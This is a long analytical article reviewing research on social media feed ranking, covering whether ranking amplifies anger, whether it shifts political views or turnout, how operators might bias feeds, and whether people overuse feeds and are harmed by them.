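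After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. This suggests the extra weight had done very little to increase activity. Anger itself may still have increased it, because angry people also write comments, and comments kept their much larger weight.

Facebook told Metz that the 2018 formula was not a "sea change", because earlier versions had also counted likes, comments and shares. A spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but a formula can reward angry posts even if it did not cause the anger.

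### Authors learn what works

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new formula for ranking posts favoured divisive material. BuzzFeed's list of things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its pieces on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

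Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the formula had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. These accounts deserve some caution, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018, which gave it reason to complain, and a party that chooses to run a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm. But several parties in different countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's own staff believed them.

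Publishers and political parties study their engagement figures and adapt on purpose, but ordinary users may become angrier online without deciding to. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They checked whether people who got more likes and shares for outrage one day expressed more of it the next.

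People expressed slightly more outrage after their outraged tweets got more feedback than usual. If those tweets got twice the usual feedback, the model predicts 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. At that rate, ten times the usual feedback would add only about 7% to 10%. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. If so, a study of experienced users will miss most of the learning.

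The result held after the researchers adjusted for how much people tweeted in general and for shared events. A big news story, for example, could make people both angry and generous with likes for several days in a row, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, and positive feedback again led to more outrage.

People responded to the outrage they saw in their networks as well as to the feedback they received. Those in politically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, were less sensitive to likes when deciding whether to express it. They could see from their feeds what was normal. A ranker that promotes angry posts could therefore encourage more of them, both by bringing more likes to the people who write them and by making anger look normal to everyone else.

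If Twitter's ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in the chronological feed too. The measured difference between the two feeds would then understate the ranking's effect over the years.

### Taking the hostility out

The most direct test is to change only how many hostile posts people see. The experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues came close to this. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the experiment, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

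For a week, the browser extension pushed these posts far down some people's feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%. For others, it added about 11 a day, an increase of 23%. Besides the brief changes in anger and sadness, feelings towards the other party also shifted. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about two points warmer, and those who saw more ended up about two and a half points colder.

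The study could have missed even a large effect on engagement. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, about double the 0.52% in their control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This conflicts with the usual view that hostility itself draws people in.

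Stray and colleagues ran their five alternative rankings for much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025. Two used Google software to rank posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked posts lower if they contained insults or moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans, a fourth showed posts that defied political stereotypes, and the last added news from reputable sources.

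Taken together, the new rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased it on X by 19 seconds. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down the feed followed this pattern, and users did not report significantly worse experiences with it. It also slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. The version that only moved constructive posts up had no significant effect on hostility, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

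The increase on X is the most interesting result, because it means X's own ranking was not keeping these people on the site for as long as it could have. However, nobody knows whether they used X less on their phones, where the ranking stayed the same.

Other experiments suggest that operators do lose some engagement when they remove hostility. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues hid toxic posts from people's feeds. Stray and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiment, cite it as causal evidence that toxic posts get more engagement.

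A much larger experiment in India found a similar trade-off. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a video app resembling TikTok that has about 200 million users. The app gave two million of them randomly chosen posts for a month, while six million others kept their personalised feeds. The study counted political posts as toxic if they attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. People with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts but also spent 35% less time on the app.

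People with random feeds spent less time on the app because the random feed also took away the cricket and the love songs. Roughly half of the fall in toxic posts came from people using the app less. People with personalised feeds saw 247 posts in the month, 19 of them toxic, while people with random feeds saw 212, of which about 14 were toxic. If the toxic share had stayed the same, people with random feeds would still have seen only about 16 toxic posts.

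The averages also combine opposite effects on different users. The people who had watched the most toxic posts before the experiment saw 49% fewer with a random feed. Those who had watched the least saw 13 toxic posts in the month instead of 10, because personalisation had been shielding them. People with random feeds were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra concludes that much of the demand comes from users' existing tastes, which a month of random posts did little to change.

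### Does anger pay?

Showing angry and hostile posts probably increases engagement a little in the short run on some platforms. The toxic-post experiment supports this, as does an internal Facebook test that *The New York Times* reported and Rathje and colleagues mention. When Facebook showed people fewer posts that users had rated "bad for the world", engagement fell, and the company decided not to adopt the change. But Facebook also stopped counting the "angry" reaction with no measurable loss of engagement, and people spent more time on X when its rankings were calmer.

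These results may differ because they came from different kinds of changes to the feed. Removing the emoji's weight left the rest of the formula intact, and the prosocial rankings replaced what they removed. Hiding toxic posts without choosing replacements leaves gaps that worse posts may fill. If so, an operator that wants a calmer feed would lose less by promoting good replacements than by deleting posts.

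In the longer run, anger could reduce engagement. Facebook's 2018 formula at first slowed the decline in comments and increased the number of people who visited each day, as Facebook wanted. (The documents conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but according to a later note that Metz read, time on the feed rose.) But by April 2018 the formula was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and in early 2019 the ranking team concluded that it no longer brought people back more often. The formula rewarded friendly comments as well as angry ones, so its declining success is only weak evidence about the effect of anger.

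In a 2018 memo, one employee compared divisive posts to fast food whose "short term value is not worth the long-term cost". An invented example shows how an operator could miss the long-term harm. Suppose hostile posts make people spend 2% more time on an app but raise the share of users who leave each month from 1% to 1.2%, and nobody new joins. The hostile feed gets more viewing time than a calm one for ten months and less from the eleventh. Its total viewing time since the start stays ahead until the twenty-second month. The hostile feed would therefore look better in a three-month test, or in a six-month test like that of Stray and colleagues, unless the engineers also noticed that two more users per thousand were leaving each month.

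They might notice and still keep the hostile feed if their targets measure activity. In 2020, Facebook's integrity team proposed to stop boosting posts that the ranker expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook had already done this for political and health posts, which reduced false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the wider change but added, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the points system itself, so the test would count each angry comment lost as 30 points against the change.

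## Can an operator use ranking to shift political views?

An operator that wanted votes rather than viewing time could get more of one side's supporters to the polls or change what people think. Facebook has raised turnout slightly, though mainly with a banner rather than its ranking. X's ranking has shifted some opinions, while experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect. It is much harder to show that an operator has deliberately favoured one side, because outsiders can see which posts appear but not why.

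### A banner on election day

Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, report a test that Facebook ran on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. About 60 million adults saw a message at the top of their feeds. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, offered an "I Voted" button and showed pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 people got the message without the pictures, and 613,000 got no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

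People who got the message with pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people in either of the other groups. The message without pictures had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the experiment produced 340,000 extra votes, about 60,000 from people who saw the message and 280,000 from their close friends. The larger figure is less certain because each close friend who got the message raised a person's probability of voting by an estimated 0.22 points, and chance alone could have produced up to 0.17.

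Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, report that turnout was 74.08% among people who got the full treatment and 73.91% among those who got none, a gap that could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 made the estimate more precise and raised it to 0.24 percentage points, which was statistically significant. The researchers estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes.

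Only part of the 2012 experiment concerned the feed itself. Besides the banner, Facebook placed posts in some people's feeds telling them that friends had voted. These posts raised turnout by an estimated 0.10 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and had no detectable effect on close friends. The evidence that a prominent message can raise turnout is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ranking can.

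The 2010 message gave neither party an obvious advantage because Facebook showed it to nearly everyone. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned that an operator could show such a message only to one party's supporters, which he called "digital gerrymandering". If two million supporters in one state saw it and responded as people did in 2010, about 7,800 more of them would vote. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, but most elections aren't that close.

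### Reordering search results

The best-known experiments on ranking and opinion concern search engines. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published them in 2015, and Epstein (2023) later submitted the paper to a US Senate committee. In four of the five experiments, Americans read about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom they barely knew. They said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine and then answered again. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, but some people saw the pages favouring one candidate first. The fifth experiment tested undecided voters in India during the 2014 election, using that election's candidates.

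| Experiment | People with biased results | Supporters of the favoured candidate, before | After | Relative increase | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, undisguised bias | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
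| India, during the election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

Epstein and Robertson report the relative increase, which makes the effect look larger. In India, the favoured candidate gained 77 supporters among 2,150 undecided voters. If 80% of an electorate is online and a tenth of those people are undecided, as in one of the paper's examples, a similar effect would move about 0.3% of the electorate to the favoured candidate. That could decide a close election, but it is a small effect for an operator that controls everyone's search results.

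Epstein and Robertson nevertheless conclude that a relative increase of at least 20% should be "relatively easy to achieve in real elections". For India, they get close to that figure by leaving out 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. They argue that a search company would not send biased results to such people. But they identified these people only afterwards, and almost any campaign would look more effective without the people it put off.

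Few participants seemed to notice the bias. In the third San Diego experiment, the researchers disguised it by swapping the third result with the 28th, and nobody showed any awareness of it. In the larger American experiment, the 120 people who did notice shifted at least as far towards the favoured candidate as those who didn't. This is a problem for the rough test that judges manipulation by whether influence survives disclosure, because people who trust a search engine may take a one-sided ranking as evidence that one candidate is better.

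According to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a replication with non-political topics, researchers have reproduced the effect several times, in full or in part. The main uncertainty is how much it matters outside the laboratory. Participants in the 2015 experiments answered immediately after a single session, and the researchers accept that the effect may fade. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. Feeds also differ from search engines, because someone searching for a candidate has reason to trust the first results, while someone scrolling may not be thinking about politics.

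### Facebook and Instagram without the ranker

Meta and a group of academics tested feeds directly during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises this and related experiments. The project published another experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, in July 2026.

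| Change to the feed | What people then saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | On Facebook, over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources and almost half as much uncivil content | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | About a third less of such content | None detected on eight measures |
| No reshared posts | Less political news | None detected |
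| Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources | About 70% less of such content | None detected, even in people who had seen a lot of it |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the ranker maintains people's political views from week to week. The researchers offer several explanations. Political news made up only about 4% of what American adults saw on Facebook, and people get information from many other sources. Opinions may be especially hard to change during a fierce presidential campaign. And people with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds Facebook was ranking.

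### Did emergency measures spoil the comparison?

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta changed its ranker during the experiment, introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranked one.

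Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that views of untrustworthy news, as a share of all news views on Facebook, fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. The correction is probably smaller, since the fall began more than a month into the experiment and the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently. However, a surge in election rumours could have hidden some of the measures' effect, which would make the correction larger.

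The criticism therefore weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranker protects people from misinformation, but doesn't remove it. It does less damage to the result on attitudes, because the two groups saw very different amounts of untrustworthy content and their opinions still didn't detectably diverge. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if people had left the ordinary ranker instead.

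Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The wider argument is about how much control Meta had. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe it, called the studies "rigorous" but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. In a November 2025 letter, *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the project's researchers, González-Bailón and Lazer, rejected the charge that they had let industry partners control how they coded variables, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. The experiment on like-minded sources, for example, used Facebook's software to classify people as liberal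 or conservative.

### Turning X's feed on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without the operator's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Since 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, the experiment tested both turning the ranker on and turning it off.

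| Outcome | Turning the ranker on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |

Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, turning the ranker on moved people's views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The margin of error runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the effect may be quite small. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other side, although Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on hostile posts did change those feelings.

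A browser extension recorded 100 posts from each kind of feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. Liberal posts were about twice as common in both, so the ranker didn't surround people with conservative opinion. Ranking changed the share of news more, cutting posts by news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%, while posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

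Turning the ranker off did not reverse the shift, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following accounts the ranker introduced them to. Participants who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts their followers would still see after returning to a chronological feed. Meta's experiments turned the ranker off for people who had used it for years, so they could have missed such an effect.

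New follows probably aren't the whole explanation. Only 3.7 more people in every hundred followed a conservative account after switching, while 7.4 more had a negative view of Zelensky. Some people may have changed their minds after reading posts the ranker added, and they would have no reason to change them back when the feed changed.

The two groups also differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, were more likely to have a college education and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast, but people who choose the chronological feed may also differ in ways that surveys don't measure. A cleaner test would turn the ranker on for a random group and then turn it off for half of them.

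### Weeks and years

An experiment lasting a few weeks can miss an influence that builds up over time. Suppose that ranking shifts an opinion by 0.02 standard deviations every three months, too little for most experiments to detect, and that a share *k* of the accumulated shift survives each quarter. The total then approaches

0.02 / (1 − *k*)

If half of the effect persists from each period to the next, the total never exceeds 0.04, which hardly matters. If 95% persists, the total approaches 0.4, and if all of it persists, the total reaches 0.8 after ten years. The long-run effect therefore depends mainly on persistence, which few experiments measure. The new follows on X are one way an effect could persist. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced growing shifts in opinion, but the experiment supplied only one side's content,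 so it can't show what happens when voters hear both sides.

Experiments on individuals also miss changes that affect everyone. If ranking leads parties to campaign more harshly, as some told Facebook it had, people with chronological feeds will see the harsher campaign too. And most studies have too few participants to detect small effects on turnout. Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in turnout, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.39 percentage points would take roughly 200,000 people in each group.

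Even so, Meta's experiments are evidence against the strongest claims. If a feed could sway a fifth of undecided voters within weeks, or if people's hostility to the other party depended on a daily supply of ranked posts, the experiments should have found an effect. Anyone who argues for a slow effect also needs to say what evidence would count against it, since any null result can be explained by saying the study was too short.

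### Has an operator done it on purpose?

Meta's emergency measures are the best-documented case of an operator deliberately changing which political posts people saw. Meta said they were meant to limit false claims about the election, not to help a candidate, though a candidate who made such claims would lose reach. The measures show that an operator can quickly change what people across a country read about an election, but not that anyone changed their mind as a result.

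The tilt on X is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranker favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Ranking for engagement could be enough to produce a tilt, and in their data, ranked-feed posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for posts in the chronological feed. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* reports that a recommender trained only on what people shared on X learned their political leanings.

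A more specific accusation is that X boosts its owner's posts. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after he was annoyed that his post about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than President Biden's. Musk denied that his posts had received an unusual boost. The code Twitter published that spring contained labels for posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans. The company said it used them only to collect statistics, and soon removed them.

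In 2024, the Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic looked for sudden changes in the reach of Musk's posts and found one around 13 July, after which his average views more than doubled. But that was the day of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, whom Musk endorsed within hours. Either a change to the ranker or a surge of interest in Musk's posts could have caused the jump, and public view counts can't distinguish between them. The Platformer report is better evidence of intent because it relied on people inside the company, though readers have to trust sources they can't identify.

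TikTok faces a different accusation, that it hides material the Chinese government dislikes. The Chinese company ByteDance owned TikTok at the time of the main audits. In December 2023, the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American research group, compared how many posts on Instagram and TikTok used particular hashtags. Hashtags about Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Tiananmen Square massacre were far rarer on TikTok than its share of other political hashtags would suggest. TikTok replied that users, not the company, choose hashtags.

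Critics also noted that Instagram is several years older than TikTok. Suppose Instagram users posted about a protest 9,000 times before TikTok launched, and users of each app then posted about it 1,000 times a year for six years. Instagram would have 15,000 posts and TikTok 6,000, even if neither company had hidden anything.

The institute later created accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and used them to search for the same sensitive topics. TikTok returned a smaller share of material critical of the Chinese government than the other two, although users engaged with such material at least as readily. This method avoids the problem of old posts, and engagement alone doesn't easily explain the result. TikTok objected that the accounts didn't behave like real users. The audit also couldn't show whether the company had ranked critical videos lower or removed them, or whether critics of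 China had posted less on an app they distrusted.

Documents come closer to showing intent. In 2019, *The Guardian* published leaked guidelines that required TikTok's moderators to remove or restrict videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. ByteDance said it had already withdrawn them. The guidelines show that the company once had such a policy, but they concern moderation and are not evidence of how the ranker worked in 2023.

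An outside audit is best at measuring what identical accounts see. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* used automated accounts on Twitter that behaved alike but began by following different sources. What the accounts saw depended strongly on those first connections, and the study found no strong or consistent political bias in the feed itself. Such a test can rule out a crude bias that applies to everyone, but not one that affects only undecided voters in one state, because no test account may resemble them. It also can't show whether the operator ordered a bias or the bias was a side effect of optimising for engagement. To determine that, an auditor would need a dated record of changes to the ranker and the reasons for them. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know the timing and exact effects of most of Meta's 63 emergency measures.

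## Do people use feeds more than they want to, and does it harm them?

Many people use feeds more than they want to. The best estimate is that poor self-control accounts for about a third of the time they spend on social media and similar apps, and many students would pay for nobody at their university to use TikTok or Instagram. Researchers disagree about whether to call this addiction. In experiments, leaving a platform makes people slightly happier on average, but platforms may seriously harm a few people without much effect on the average.

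### Paying people to put the phone down

Someone who scrolls for three hours a day may simply enjoy it, so time alone doesn't reveal overuse. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, looked instead for two things that many economists treat as the ingredients of addiction. One is habit formation, in which using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, in which people use an app more than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. Their model has a line for each:

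habit tomorrow = ρ × (habit today + use today)

value of use in the moment = value judged in advance + γ × use

Here ρ (0 ≤ ρ < 1) sets how much of a habit survives from one period to the next, and γ measures temptation. If γ is zero, people stop when they planned to. The higher γ is, the longer they continue past that point.

In spring 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Unlike the limits built into phones, most of these could not be overridden immediately.

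| Treatment | Change in daily use |
|---|---|
| Bonus, during the three weeks it applied | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Bonus, first three weeks after it ended | −19 minutes |
| Bonus, next three weeks | −12 minutes |
| Time limits, over 12 weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

People who had earned the bonus still used the apps less after the money stopped, as expected if the apps are habit-forming. Participants had forecast this accurately but hardly acted on it. They knew about the bonus three weeks ahead, and cutting down early would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account.

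The limits are better evidence of self-control problems, because someone who always stops on time has no use for a tool that stops them. Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78% of those with the tool set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

The researchers got from 22 minutes to about a third of all use by allowing for habit. In a simplified version of their model, each minute of regular daily use creates demand for another *h* minutes, so removing 22 minutes of temptation eventually reduces use by 22/(1 − *h*) minutes. In the full model, the total is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use before the experiment, which corresponds to an *h* of about 0.54.

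More than half of those 48 minutes come from the model, not the direct effect of the limits, and depend on assumptions such as habits fading at a steady rate. The researchers also assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If the limits removed only some of them, the true share would be higher. But the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and the same tool would probably have achieved less if people had had to find it in a menu. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. In June 2026, *Digital addiction*, a Brookings policy brief by the same economists, still gave a figure of about one-third, based on the same experiment.

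The estimate gives a rough idea of how many unwanted minutes may count as successes in an engagement score, but it doesn't measure how much of the overuse a ranker causes. It includes web browsers, which participants also found tempting but which don't rank posts, and it leaves out TikTok.

### Staying because everyone else does

A person with perfect self-control can still spend hours on an app they wish didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students first gave a price for leaving by themselves, then for leaving together with the other participating students at their university. Finally, they said whether they wanted everyone in this group, including themselves, to leave, and how much they would pay or accept for that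 to happen.

| Average valuation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted if the others left too | $40 | $36 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| What non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |

Of the active users, 64% on TikTok and 48% on Instagram were worse off because the platform existed, judging by their own valuations.

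The first and third rows compare use with different alternatives, so they don't contradict each other. Let *U* be the value of using the app and *N* the value of staying off while everyone else uses it, both measured against a world without the app. The payment a user would need to leave while everyone else stays is *U* − *N*, and the value of the app existing is *U*. For TikTok, *U* is −$28 and *U* − *N* is $59, so *N* must be −$87. The average user is therefore $28 worse off on TikTok than in a world without it, but would be $87 worse off as the only one not using it, and so stays.

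The money was less certain than it sounds, because the mass departure would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt about the departure probably didn't create the result. To check whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the exercise with map apps, and people wanted to keep those. In the version that the *American Economic Review* published in December 2025, the researchers again found that the two platforms left students worse off overall. But college students live unusually close to the people they follow, and a 50-year-old may have less to fear from missing a post.

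When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. People can be caught in this trap without having weak willpower, so a time limit wouldn't remove it. An operator can also strengthen the trap by giving people more to lose by staying away, for instance by tying a messaging service to the feed.

### Is it an addiction?

The economists' definition of addiction could include someone with a mild weakness for biscuits. Clinicians use stricter criteria, and they have no agreed diagnosis for social media addiction. The psychologist Esther Rincón explains in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) that neither the American diagnostic manual nor the World Health Organization's lists it. Researchers often adapt questionnaires about drugs or gambling, so whatever they find is likely to look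 like addiction.

In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues tried to avoid this by measuring people's willingness to work for time on an app. Participants repeatedly chose whether to make a physical or mental effort, adjusted to their ability, to earn that time. The researchers used a model to estimate each person's "wanting", a general readiness to work for the reward, from these choices. The theory that wanting becomes separate from liking in addiction predicts that wanting should be high even when people don't enjoy the reward much.

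In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 worked to watch TikTok in one session and Netflix in another. They liked TikTok less than Netflix but didn't want it more. The evidence that they wanted both equally is weak, because the data were only about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok, as the theory predicts, but only because people liked it less.

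The second experiment compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. Everyone worked for ordinary TikTok and for a version without colour or sound. People with an addiction tend to keep pursuing a reward after it has become less pleasant, so the self-described addicts should have been less put off by the grey, silent version. But they were no less sensitive to the change than the others. They also liked ordinary TikTok more, and lost more enjoyment when the colour and sound were removed.

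Across everyone in the experiment, however, liking fell sharply for the grey version but wanting didn't fall at all. Taken alone, this looks like the insensitivity the researchers were testing for, but it may instead mean that a measure of general readiness to work is poor at detecting a drop in a reward's value. The comparison with Netflix also has a weakness, because autoplay may make Netflix itself hard to resist. The experiments count against simply equating TikTok with a drug, but they don't rule out every kind of addiction.

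Gunschera and colleagues didn't test, for example, whether a phone's buzz triggers a craving or whether heavy users struggle to hold back a response. Those processes are central to the I-PACE model of Matthias Brand, a psychologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, which describes how personality, mood, craving and weakened control reinforce one another. According to *Why We Can't Stop* (Fischer, 2026), a study led by Brand has validated the model with data on gaming, social media, shopping and pornography. Both groups of researchers could be right if people who can't stop scrolling have trouble with restraint but don't crave TikTok the way a drug user craves a drug.

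### Two per cent, ten per cent or eighteen?

Estimates of how many people have a problem differ, as do the definitions. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. A year later, an expert commission convened by *The Lancet Psychiatry* estimated that problematic internet use may affect more than 10% of the world's population.

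These figures don't conflict, because they count different things. According to *Problematic internet use* (2026), the commission's category covers gaming, social media, shopping, compulsive searching for information, excessive research into one's own health and some sexual behaviour. Suppose five such problems each affect 2.5% of people. If the problems occur independently, 11.9% of people have at least one of them. If the same people have all five, the figure is 2.5%. So more than 10% of people could have a problem with some part of the internet even if only a small share have a problem with any one feed.

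The cut-off researchers choose matters just as much. If questionnaire scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off two standard deviations above the average includes about 2% of people, while a cut-off 0.9 standard deviations above it includes about 18%. The commission accepts that studies use different definitions and are hard to compare.

José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, objects to the category of problematic internet use. In SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un* (2026), he compares it to "problematic use of the urban environment", since people do countless different things online. He worries that grouping them together trivialises real disorders such as gambling. He also notes that the commission's report is not an empirical study, and argues that it cites evidence selectively and leaves out prominent sceptics. His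 criticism seems right about the headline number, which is weak evidence about feeds.

The 2% figure represents about eight people, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 4% through chance alone. The participants' average age was 44, and teenagers might answer very differently. Rincón reports seeing serious cases among children, with failure at school and conflict at home, though people in her field rarely see patients whose complaint is Instagram itself.

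Calling the problem an addiction may also make it worse. In a second study, Anderson and Wood asked some of 824 Instagram users to think of their use as an addiction. Those users then felt less in control and blamed themselves and the platform more. The researchers suspect that news coverage spread the label, because they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". These counts show that journalists prefer the word "addiction", but not that readers got their beliefs from the news.

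I think the limits experiment is more useful than any of these percentages for judging whether a feed works against its users, because it measures compulsive use in the ordinary sense of continuing when you want to stop. Losing an hour's sleep every night to a feed you meant to close is a harm whether or not your brain responds as a gambler's would.

### What happens when people leave

People can use feeds more than they want to without becoming unhappy. In the 2020 experiment, the people who earned the bonus reported better concentration and less distraction, but no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. However, they had only cut down their use, while other researchers have paid people to leave a platform altogether.

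For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Two much larger experiments followed in 2020 as part of Meta's election project, one with about 20,000 people on Facebook and the other with about 15,500 on Instagram. Some stayed off for six weeks, and the control group stayed off for only the first week.

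| Platform and time away | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Facebook, four weeks in 2018 | 0.09 |
| Facebook, six weeks in 2020 | 0.060 |
| Instagram, six weeks in 2020 | 0.041 |

The first row is an index of several kinds of well-being, and the other rows combine happiness, anxiety and depression. An improvement of 0.06 is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who left Facebook has a 51.7% chance of feeling better than a randomly chosen person who stayed, compared with 50% if leaving made no difference.

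Even this estimate may be too high, because people know whether they have left, and someone who has read that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better and say so. But it could also be too low, because a person who leaves alone is still harmed by being left out, and the students' valuations suggest that this harm is large. An experiment on scattered individuals can't measure what would happen if their friends left too.

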